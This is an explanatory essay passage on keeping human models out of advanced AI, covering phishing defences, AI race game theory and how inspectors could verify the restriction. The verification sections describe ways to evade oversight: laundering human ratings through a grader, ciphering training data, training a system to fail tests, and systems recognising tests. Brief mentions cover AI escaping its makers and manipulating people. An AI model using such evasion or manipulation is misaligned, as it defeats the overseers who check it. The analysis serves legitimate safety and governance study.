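- **Authentication** checks who sent a message or is trying to log in, for example with a cryptographic signature or a physical security key.
- **Provenance records** show where a file came from and who has changed it.
- **Formally verified software** comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, which rules out whole classes of flaws that an intruder could use.
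- **Access limits** restrict what each account can do and can require a second person to approve dangerous actions.

Czybik and colleagues recommend technical controls such as access limits and multi-factor login as the most reliable protection against phishing, because some people will always click. According to its governance framework, OpenAI already protects its unreleased models with encryption, multi-party approval and restricted outgoing connections. These measures work the same way whether the intruder is a criminal, a foreign agency or an AI system that has escaped its makers.

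A science-only system could be particularly good at verifying software, since a computer can check its proofs. The developer could give the verified software away, which partly answers the objection that a restrained developer can't protect anyone else. However, secure software wouldn't stop an escaped system from causing harm in other ways.

### One message to a laboratory employee

Suppose a technician at a restrained developer gets an email that seems to come from a colleague. It mentions a project they share and asks the technician to log in through a link and approve a file transfer.

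The mail server checks the signature and finds that the message came from an outside address, without analyzing its text. If the attacker has taken over the colleague's real account, this check misses the message and the technician may click the link. The link leads to a fake login page, but the technician's security key works only with the real site, so the attacker gets no usable login. Even if the attacker gets in some other way, the technician's account can't open the company's most sensitive files, and a second person must approve any large transfer.

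Now suppose the email comes from the colleague's real account and only asks why last week's experiment failed. The technician is allowed to discuss this with the colleague, so the email passes every technical check. Someone has to notice that the colleague doesn't usually write like this or has no reason to ask, which requires a model of the colleague.

The restriction applies only to AI systems, so the developer's staff can still use their own understanding of people to judge messages, train one another and try to predict what a rival will do. The developer can also replace some of that judgement with a simple rule, such as confirming every request for unpublished results by phone. This takes time, but it works even when the message is completely convincing.

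Training helps less reliably. Czybik and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether it works. At their university, the share of people who clicked on generic phishing emails fell from 5–7% in 2024 to about 4%. Training may explain the drop, but staff holidays may too. The personalised emails still fooled 10%.

AI can probably recognise deceptive messages better than older filters, but only if it understands people. The university's commercial filter flagged one of 3,949 test emails. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model, on a different set of 381 emails, and it classified 97.25% correctly without flagging any genuine ones. But a test this small could easily miss a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, which would mean 50 false alarms a day at a company that gets 10,000 genuine emails daily.

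Even a very good filter wouldn't replace access limits. Suppose 500 employees each get one personalised email, and 10% of them would click. Without a filter, about 50 people click. If a filter catches 97.25% of the emails and each employee's result is independent, the expected number of clicks falls to about 1.4, but the chance that at least one person clicks is still

$$1-(1-0.0275 \times 0.10)^{500} \approx 0.75$$

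Restrained developers can defend their computers fairly well without human models in their AI if they limit the damage one compromised account can do. That limit lets a company manage with a worse phishing filter. A company remains in serious danger if a single click can expose everything.

Public debates and negotiations are harder to defend, because an AI that argues openly doesn't need to forge anything. Some defences still don't require a human model. A platform could slow AI accounts down and shorten their messages. In an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, these limits removed the AI's advantage over coached debaters. A government could insist on the same limits in written negotiations. But neither measure would affect conversations with a rival's own chatbot, and an AI held to human speed was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters.

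### A small defender that models people

A restrained developer could compromise by using a small, separate language model to screen incoming messages. This wouldn't break a promise to keep human models out of its advanced AI, but it would clearly break one that covered every AI system the company runs.

A filter is also compatible with the purpose of the restriction, within limits. A filter that can only mark messages as suspicious has little opportunity to deceive its overseers, and it can't do much harm if it has no access to the laboratory's other systems. The developer must keep the filter's judgements out of the main system's training data. Otherwise the main system could learn what makes people suspicious, which is the kind of knowledge the restriction is meant to keep out.

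Such a model can be unsafe even if it is small. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues took a language model with only 8 billion parameters and chose its replies using a second model, trained to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as that of a version of GPT-4o. The limits on what the filter can do therefore matter more than its number of parameters.

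The developer could buy a filter from another company instead of building one, but the best candidates are rivals' general models, such as Claude in the phishing test. The developer would then depend on a rival to detect attacks that might come from that rival, and would have to let the rival's system read private mail. A small open model running on the developer's own computers would avoid both problems, though it may miss more attacks.

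Attackers will also adapt to the developer's filter. If the developer responds each time with a larger model that knows more about its staff, it could gradually build the kind of system it gave up. It can avoid this by setting a limit on the filter's capabilities in advance and responding to better attacks with tighter access limits, even when these slow the laboratory down.

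## How rivals respond to one party's restraint

When one developer gives up human models, its rivals may follow, carry on as before, or push harder because they see a chance to get ahead. Their response depends partly on how dangerous they think human models are.

### Two games

Suppose two developers each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep human models out of their systems ("restrict") or build human-modeling systems ("model"). This table gives one developer's payoff in two versions of the game. The numbers are invented, and the same table applies to the rival.

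| Developer | Rival | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts | Restricts | 3 | 4 |
| Models | Restricts | 4 | 3 |
| Restricts | Models | 0 | 0 |
| Models | Models | 1 | 1 |

In the first game, a developer that models gets 4 points instead of 3 if its rival restricts, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival models. Modeling is always better by one point, so both developers model and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had restricted. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

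In the second game, the best choice depends on the rival. If the rival restricts with probability $p$, restricting is better when

$$4p + 0(1-p) > 3p + 1(1-p)$$

which simplifies to $4p > 1 + 2p$, or $p > \tfrac{1}{2}$. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the other one probably will. Both developers restricting is a stable outcome, and so is both modeling.

An unconditional promise to restrict has opposite effects in the two games. In the first, if the rival believes the promise, it models humans and gets 4, while the restrained developer gets 0. In the second, if the rival believes the promise, its best response is to restrict too, and both get 4. The restrained developer needs to know which game its rival is playing, and it can't tell from its own payoffs.

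If the developers play the first game repeatedly, a conditional promise to restrict can work. Suppose each developer restricts until the other models humans, and then models humans in every later round. A developer that cheats gains one point in that round but loses two in each later one, so cheating doesn't raise its expected score as long as the chance of another round is at least one third. An unconditional promise fails because it removes the threat of retaliation.

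### Beliefs about danger

The first game can turn into the second if the developers come to believe that human models are dangerous enough. Suppose the first game's payoffs leave out the risk of catastrophe, and let $c$ be the expected harm to each developer once anyone builds a human-modeling system (the chance of a catastrophe times its cost, in the same points). Suppose also that the danger comes from a flaw common to all such systems, so that a second system adds nothing to it. Joint restriction still pays 3, but every other payoff falls by $c$. Restricting is then better when

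$$3p - c(1-p) > (4-c)p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

which simplifies to $p > 1/c$. If $c$ is below 1, no level of trust is enough and the developers are still in the first game. At $c = 2$ the threshold is one half, as in the second game. At $c = 10$, a 10% chance that the rival restricts is enough.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) describes a similar condition in RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Mutual restraint becomes stable when the risk from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first.

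The result changes if each system adds a separate danger. With $c = 2$ and an independent 10% risk from each system, a developer should restrict even if its rival is certain to model humans, because its own system would add 1.8 points of expected harm for one point of gain. A developer that strongly believes in the danger may therefore face a stag hunt or have good reason to restrict whatever its rival does, depending on how much of the danger the rival has already created.

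Fear of falling behind discourages restraint. If restricting alone were four points worse than modeling alongside the rival, rather than one point worse, the threshold at $c = 2$ in the common-flaw version would rise from one half to four fifths. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

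*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against treating the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the second game, a developer that visibly races lowers its rival's estimate of $p$, so the rival has less reason to restrict.

This suggests that a restrained developer should publish whatever evidence it has that human models are dangerous. If a rival thinks $c$ is close to zero, promises will not persuade it to follow, but good evidence might.

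### When caution costs speed

The two games allow only a yes-or-no choice. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), each team chooses how careful to be. Most later race models build on the same trade-off between speed and safety.

In one model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e = 1$, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

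Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $es$. But the team would have won with probability $1/n$ anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance at

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

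or at full safety if this comes out above 1. With $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger entirely.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the point where every team is doing the best it can, and don't consider what happens if one team commits to full safety. For two teams with $\mu = e = 1$, the answer follows from their assumptions. If Team A is fully safe and Team B knows it, B wins with probability $1 - s^2/2$, where $s$ is B's safety level. B's expected payoff is then $s(1 - s^2/2)$, which is highest at $s = \sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82.

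| Team A's policy | Team B's safety | Chance of disaster | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same safety level as B | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Full safety, but B doesn't know | 0.50 | 44% | 0.13 |
| Full safety, and B knows | 0.82 | 12% | 0.33 |

Most of the benefit comes from B's response. Once B knows that A won't cut corners, it can be much more careful and still win two races out of three. A does better too, because it wins one race in three and never causes a disaster. If A holds back in secret, it loses most of its chance of winning and B remains as reckless as before.

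This case is unusually favourable to one-sided restraint, because with more teams the others still have to race one another. If one of five teams dropped out, the formula for four teams would apply, and the chance of disaster would fall only from 80% to 75%.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams know each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is only slightly ahead cuts its precautions to keep its lead. So a restrained developer may want rivals to know about its restraint but not how capable its systems are.

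A rival would probably respond less to a restriction on human models than the model predicts. Safety in the model is a single quantity that any team can raise or lower. A rival under less pressure might test its human-modeling system for longer, but nothing in the model implies that it would remove the human models.

### When everyone shares the ruin

Tan is much more pessimistic. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy AGI, which is worth $V$ if it is aligned. Deployment costs $I$. The AGI is aligned with probability $\pi$, which rises with time spent on safety research, and otherwise both players suffer a loss $D$. If the winner takes everything, the two players' expected payoffs are

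$$\text{Leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad\qquad \text{Follower: } -(1-\pi)D$$

The expected loss from ruin, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. Leading is therefore better whenever $\pi V > I$, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

Suppose $V = 60$, $D = 100$, $I = 10$ and $\pi = 0.5$. Deploying has an expected payoff of −30, but letting the rival deploy gives −50. If $D$ rises to 1,000, the payoffs become −480 and −500, and deploying is still 20 points better. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

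The region gets larger still if each player thinks it is the more careful one. If the player above believes its own AGI has a 0.6 probability of being aligned and its rival's has 0.5, deploying first seems to prevent another 10 points of expected harm. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". A company uses the same reasoning when it says it must build human-modeling AI because its rivals would do so less carefully.

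The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy regardless. In the example, if the rival would also wait, waiting has a payoff of 0 for now, which is better than −30. Tan accepts this assumption because the model describes a race already under way, whereas RAND's describes players who haven't started. In Tan's model, one party's caution lowers the total risk only if the rival can't deploy soon or also decides to wait. Reliable monitoring could show the leader that it has time, but it could also set off a final sprint if a player that is behind learns that its rival is nearly ready.

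Both of Tan's remedies change what the winner gets. If the two players split the value of a successful AGI equally, neither has any reason to rush. The leader would also slow down if it had to put up a large enough deposit and would forfeit it for deploying without independent safety certification. The ideal deposit is twice the cost of global ruin, which nobody could pay, but Tan argues that smaller deposits would help.

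### How far rivals slow down

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about commitments. Firms in its model divide limited resources between speed and safety. Being first is very valuable, but an unsafe AGI could destroy everything. As the number of firms grows, the industry puts more of its resources into speed and the risk rises. When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

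According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. The mechanism is the same as in the two-team example above, and it also fails if the other firms don't believe the commitment.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this response with three labs that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the baseline, each lab spends 50% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a deliberately high figure taken from a published scenario. If one lab cuts its share to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A common rule that held all three labs to the same low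 share would reduce it to 6%.

Most of that fall comes from the restrained lab itself. On Gan's assumptions, the chance of catastrophe would have been about 61% if the other two labs had stayed at 50%, so their slowdown accounts for only about four of the 18 points. One lab's restraint still achieves a meaningful share, 27%, of what a common rule would, but a developer shouldn't expect its rivals to contribute much of that.

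In Gan's model, when one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize for winning is large enough compared with what a lab is worth without it. The prize must be worth more than three times as much with three labs, and more than eight times as much with four. Below those levels, the rivals speed up.

Countries face a further problem, because a rival can learn from the leader and then overtake it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind gets 81% of its early progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower gains less and less from that knowledge as the gap closes, and it needs 12 months to catch up. But some rules that make the leader safer increase global risk, because they slow the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up with very capable AI of its own.

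If rivals copy much of their work on modeling people from the leading developer, their progress will slow once that developer gives up human models. This would help the leader only a little if several other companies are just as good at modeling people, as they seem to be now.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find something very like the two small games in a model where two firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of it. Whether a firm does better by racing depends on how quickly the danger grows:

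- If the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't keep up a joint slowdown.
- In a middle range, both racing and a joint slowdown are stable.
- If the danger is high, racing at all costs is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

In the middle range, a firm can't bring about a joint slowdown just by slowing down. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up. If the rival races throughout, the firm ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, so racing is the better reply to such a rival.

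Secrecy makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain. If firms see each other's progress only after a delay, one can build a lead before the other reacts, and in much of the middle range the slowdown survives only if the delay is short. This doesn't contradict the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that information is dangerous, because the teams in their model learn how strong their rivals are, while the firms here learn whether a rival has abandoned the slowdown.

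### An experiment with people

The models assume that companies calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited participants online, put them in pairs and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. Each could see the other's previous choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

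A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. In each round, two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If one chose safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasted nine. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

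Unsafe choices also created a risk of losing everything, but only for a player who won or tied. The probability was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't. They added the 10% version later.

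The design may help explain the first failure, because raising the maximum risk barely changed the reward for a single unsafe choice. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, one unsafe choice is enough to win. At a 90% maximum, that choice carries a setback risk of only 10% and has an expected payoff of about 99 points, compared with 59 if both players always play safe. At a 60% maximum, the expected payoff is about 103.

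In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had played unsafe. Players who were behind tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, though the evidence for this was weaker and depended on what they had just done. Players whose first choice was unsafe were also more likely to make unsafe choices later.

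These findings suggest that restraint can spread, since players whose opponents had just played safe took fewer risks. But the restrained player falls half a step behind whenever the opponent plays unsafe, and falling behind seems to tempt people to abandon restraint. A developer that avoids human models should perhaps worry as much about whether it will stay restrained as about whether its rivals will.

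The experiment can't show that one player's move caused the other's, because each choice depends on everything that happened earlier. Fernández Domingos and Han also didn't vary the amount of competition, so they can't say how people would have played without a rival. Players couldn't make binding promises, which are crucial in the race models. The biggest difference from AI is that an unsafe player endangered only their own winnings, so nobody could protect anyone else by holding back.

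To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who copy successful strategies. At a 10% maximum risk, always playing unsafe did best. At 60%, starting unsafe and then copying the opponent did best, and at 90%, starting safe and then copying the opponent did best. The simulation matched the broad pattern of the data best when its players behaved quite randomly.

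### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the race with seven language models as players and extended it to groups of up to five. The two-player version used the same rules as the human one. In larger groups, each round's benefit depended on how many players chose safe development.

The models first answered 41 questions that tested their understanding of the game's rules, scores and current state. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Rewording the task or supplying correct arithmetic could also change their choices, even though the game was the same.

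The models had no common strategy. Two models that played unsafe about equally often could respond very differently to an opponent's move or to falling behind, and adding players didn't consistently make them more or less safe. Pham and colleagues treat their results as exploratory and specific to the models and prompts they tested. The repetition therefore doesn't confirm the human finding that unsafe play follows unsafe play, and simulated races between language models seem a poor way to predict how a rival company will respond to restraint.

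### The renunciation of biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, regardless of what the Soviet Union did. His advisers thought the weapons were unpredictable and added little for a country that already had nuclear weapons. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from American work how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

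At first, the Soviet response looked like a success for one-sided restraint. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, but the Soviet Union wanted one that also covered chemical weapons. In 1971 it dropped this demand, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for routine inspections.

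The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

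The Soviet decision has two plausible explanations, which correspond to the two games. Soviet leaders may have wanted to be the only side with the weapons, as in the first game. Or, as in the second, they may have thought the Americans were cheating too, so that in their view the probability of real restraint was well below one half. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. If so, the renunciation had little more effect on them than secret restraint has on Team B. The United States had stopped, but it got little of the benefit that a credible commitment brings in the race models.

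Even so, American restraint doesn't look like a mistake. It ended one large weapons programme and probably made the treaty easier to reach, and there is no sign that the United States suffered militarily for lack of biological weapons. The country could tolerate cheating by a rival because it had nuclear weapons and kept its defensive research. Its situation was closer to the case where restricting is better whatever the rival does than to either of the small games.

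A developer deciding whether to give up human models faces a harder choice than Nixon did when he gave up biological weapons. Nixon's advisers didn't think the United States needed the weapons, while human models are central to what AI companies sell. One AI company also can't bind its competitors the way Nixon could bind the whole country. And biological weapons offered no prospect of a permanent lead, the prize that drives competition in most of the race models.

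This case also differs in what must be taken on trust. The Soviet Union had to hide its weapons, but today's developers openly advertise AI that understands people, and no treaty forbids it. A restrained developer's rivals would have to take its restraint on trust, since a company could sell a science-only system in public and still use a human-modeling one inside its own laboratories.

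## How anyone could check that an AI has no human models

To check that a developer has kept human models out of its AI, an inspector has to show that something is absent. The system's size doesn't settle the question, because a system of any size could have or lack such models. No established test can certify that a trained system knows almost nothing about people, so the inspector would have to gather evidence from several places and would probably end up with some confidence rather than proof.

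### What chip counts can show

Many plans for verifying AI agreements start with chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that advanced AI chips are fairly specialised and have a large physical footprint, whereas a training dataset has a small one. Ten trillion tokens of text would fit on a few hard drives.

Suppose two companies each run 10,000 chips for three months. One trains a system on protein structures and formal proofs, and the other trains one on chat logs. Their electricity bills and the amount of computation they use could be the same.

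*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the size of a training run as a proxy for danger, partly because the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough to check it more directly. But size is a poor measure of whether a system models humans. A huge system for protein chemistry could exceed a limit on training size, while the 8-billion-parameter language model that Hackenburg and colleagues made as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o would probably be far below it.

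Inspectors still need to account for a developer's chips. Otherwise the developer could show them a science-only system and train a human-modeling one in another building. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to check that declared uses of computing power follow the rules and that there are no large undeclared uses. Their methods are meant for work that uses thousands of chips for months. Inspectors could use them to check a rule about 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the second rule with very little computing. A ban on human models is much closer to a rule about all the data.

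### Training data

For the strict form of the restriction, the simplest rule is a list of permitted data, such as formal proofs, simulations and laboratory measurements. An inspector would get the dataset and draw documents from it at random. If a fraction $f$ of the documents breaks the rule, the chance that $n$ draws all miss them is

$$(1-f)^n$$

If 0.1% of the documents were forbidden, a random sample of 3,000 would include at least one about 95% of the time. But 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens is 10 billion tokens of human text, more than some early language models were trained on. If only one document in a million were forbidden, the inspector would need to sample about 3 million to have the same chance of finding one, so software would have to do the reading.

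In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) show that automatic filtering can work well for a narrow subject. They wanted language models that knew little about biological weapons, and used related but harmless biology as a test case. A simple program flagged documents with at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the total. In one version of the filter, a small language model then reviewed the flagged documents so that harmless ones could be kept. This filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

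The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the biology removed from their training data and about as well on everything else. Most earlier safeguards failed within a few hundred steps of hostile retraining, but the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing material.

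Human models would be much harder to filter out than the dangerous biology, which was in a small share of the documents, because nearly everything people write shows something about how people think. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. They discuss two other 2025 projects that removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. Human modeling probably falls between precise knowledge and a general tendency, since it includes facts about people and a general skill at predicting them.

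The resistance to retraining may not carry over either. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good material. The biology texts they used for retraining came from another team's collection of datasets and tests, which cost more than $200,000 to make. Human writing, by contrast, is free, and 300 million tokens of it is about 3,000 novels.

Inspecting the dataset is useful only if the developer really trained on it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check this:

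1. The developer computes a digital fingerprint of every item in the dataset and combines them into one number. This number fixes the model's random starting values and the order of the data, so changing a single item changes both.
2. The developer saves copies of the model during training and gives them to the inspector with the data and the code.
3. The inspector tests whether each copy is unusually good at predicting the data it has just seen. Models briefly memorise recent material, so a copy that hasn't done so is suspicious.
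4. The inspector repeats a few stretches of training and compares the results with the developer's copies.

The new tests add about 1.3% to the cost of training, not counting the repeated stretches. They work well against a developer that swaps one dataset for another, but secret additions are harder to catch because the inspector can't test for memorisation of data that nobody has disclosed. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues added computer code to one of 18 stretches of training on web text. The addition was 5% of that stretch, or about 0.3% of the whole run, and it caused a visible jump in the model's weights. A developer could hide the jump by leaving out an equal amount of declared data, and the tests would miss a modest addition confined to a few stretches. Such an addition could still contain a lot of data, since even 0.01% of a run at today's scale is a billion tokens.

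A developer might also disguise human text as other data, for example by writing chat messages in the letters that biologists use for proteins. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the data have the statistical patterns expected of their claimed type, and tracing samples to their origin. A simple cipher would leave the patterns of language intact. Strong encryption would hide them from the inspector, but also from the system in training unless the training code secretly decrypted the data, so the inspector has to read that code too.

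Choi and colleagues' method would expose valuable secrets, because the developer must hand over its data, code and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes running the checks on a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust, so that the inspector never sees the material directly. Cryptographers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove what it trained on without revealing it, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes these as still at the stage of definitions and prototypes. A restrained developer would risk only its own trade secrets, not anyone's privacy, because its data should contain no customer conversations or medical histories.

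### Environments and feedback

A system can also learn about people from its rewards, especially when people judge its reasoning as well as its results. At the end of the 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah admitted to having missed this at first.

Human ratings can give an AI a lot of information. When a computer checks a proof and reports only whether it is valid, the system gets at most one bit per attempt, and that bit is about mathematics. A person who rates the reasoning from 1 to 10 can supply up to 3.3 bits per rating, or up to 3.3 million bits over a million ratings. Most of those bits may concern the quality of the work, but some reflect the rater's taste, patience and blind spots.

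Garrabrant thought this affected even methods that don't seem to need anything specifically human. In one such method, people break a hard problem into smaller ones and an AI learns from how they do it. Garrabrant believed the method should work almost as well with well-intentioned aliens in place of the people. Donald Hobson objected that people who are only solving equations still reveal things about themselves through side channels. Garrabrant accepted this in theory but hoped such a system could do something very useful before the leaks mattered.

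An inspector would see the training environment, the program that assigns rewards and a record of any human judgements. The obvious way to cheat is to pass human judgements through another AI. A developer could train a grader on human approval, call its output an "elegance score" and truthfully report that no person had rated the system's work. The inspector would therefore have to examine where the grader came from as carefully as the system itself.

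Reinforcement learning is also technically harder to check. Choi and colleagues' method doesn't cover it, because the system generates much of its own data during training and nobody can fix the order of that data in advance. An environment like AlphaGo Zero's would be the easiest to certify, because its rules are short and public, and they are the only source of reward. If a company has built thousands of private training tasks, inspecting them could reveal much of what makes its systems good.

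If a developer uses failed inspections as feedback and retrains its system until it passes, the system may still have human models that are hard to find. Kumar and Garrabrant saw this problem in repeated audits of the transit designs. Limiting the number of attempts would help, as would keeping some tests secret.

### Inside the trained system

Garrabrant's case for the restriction depends on inspectors being able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. Garrabrant guessed that learning to do this might take 20 years of serious work, and saw no hope of telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. Helping and manipulating both involve predicting how a person will react, so the thoughts may look nearly the same to an inspector.

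Shah was much more optimistic about oversight. If Shah is right, inspectors may eventually be able to recognise manipulation directly, and there would be less reason to ban human models. If inspection tools stay too crude to find human models, nobody can enforce a ban by inspecting the AI. Garrabrant's argument therefore holds only if the tools are good enough to detect thinking about people but not good enough to judge its purpose.

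Garrabrant described the signal to look for in terms of the mutual information between a system and people. If $X$ is the activity in part of an AI system and $Y$ is a person's behaviour, it is

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the behaviour, in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains after looking at the system. Suppose a reviewer approves half of all designs, which is one bit of uncertainty. If the system's activity lets an inspector predict each decision with 90% accuracy, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. At 60% accuracy it is only about 0.03.

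Garrabrant called this a rough guide, not the actual test, partly because it catches too much. A weather model shares information with people's behaviour, because people carry umbrellas when it rains, but it contains no model of people. Hobson suggested measuring only the information that remains after accounting for physics and other background facts. An inspector who already knows whether it is raining learns nothing more about umbrellas from the weather model.

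Mutual information is also impractical to compute for a large system, and it assumes a known range of possible situations with a probability for each. Garrabrant thought the right concept might be something like "logical mutual information", which nobody has invented yet. Garrabrant's closest practical comparison was an audit of credit-scoring software that tests whether the program's internal values reveal an applicant's race. Finding human models would require a much better version of this test.

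Researchers already use this kind of check on language models. It is called a probe, a simple program designed to read one fact from a system's internal activity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Yida Chen and colleagues used probes on a Llama 2 chat model to read its estimates of a user's age, gender, education and social class. Changing those estimates changed the model's answers, which suggests the model was using them.

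Finding human models in a chatbot is much easier than showing that a physics system has none. A probe may find nothing just because the system stores the information in a more complicated way. The inspector also has to guess what to look for. A probe for a user's age needs conversations with users of different ages, which a system that accepts only equations can't have. An inspector could instead test whether the system's activity reveals who wrote a puzzle or which of two correct answers a reviewer would prefer.

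To use probes, an inspector needs access to the weights, which are what a thief would most want to steal. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas on chips that would run only code both sides had approved, but warn that existing chips may not be safe against a determined state. The inspector must also check that the system being inspected is the one the developer uses. Comparing digital fingerprints of the weights would reveal a swap.

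### Behaviour

Psychologists test whether children understand other minds with stories about false beliefs. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands what Sally knows will say Sally will look for it in the basket. An inspector could give an AI system similar problems, along with tests of bargaining, persuasion and guessing what a reviewer will approve.

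Questioning the system exposes fewer secrets than any other method, but it is also the easiest to cheat. A developer could train its system to fail the test, or route the inspector's questions to a weaker system. Some systems may recognise a test without any help from the developer.

A high score would be fairly good but imperfect evidence of a problem, because a system might solve Sally's puzzle by general logic about what any agent has observed. Garrabrant and Shah would probably have counted that against the system too, since they thought a ban of this kind should cover reasoning about agents in general. Garrabrant considered such reasoning less dangerous than reasoning about people, but still dangerous.

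A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. O'Brien and colleagues warn that tests like theirs set only a lower limit on how badly a system could behave, since a better attack might bring out worse behavior. Scores can also overstate what a system knows. On the public four-choice biology test they started from, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%.

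Trying to teach the system is a better test of whether it lacks a skill. Ordinary safety training often hides a skill without removing it, and a little retraining brings it back. An inspector could train a copy of the system on a small amount of human text and see how quickly it learns to predict people. If it learns far faster than a comparable system with a known history, it probably had human models already. But a very capable scientific system might just learn fast, as Shah feared, and the inspector couldn't easily tell which explanation was right.

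### Human models that nobody put there

Implicit human models are the hardest to check for, because an honest developer may build them into an AI without knowing it. One commenter on Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal thought people would probably fail to notice such models, since people are bad at distinguishing facts about the world from facts about how they see it. On this view, developers should build systems that stay safe despite human influence rather than try to remove all of it.

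Another commenter argued that the safety measures Kumar and Garrabrant had listed as avoiding human models often don't avoid them. Some of these measures penalise an AI for changing the world too much. A designer has to decide which differences count as changes, ignoring some, such as the position of every air molecule, and including others, such as whether a vase is broken. That choice reflects what people care about.

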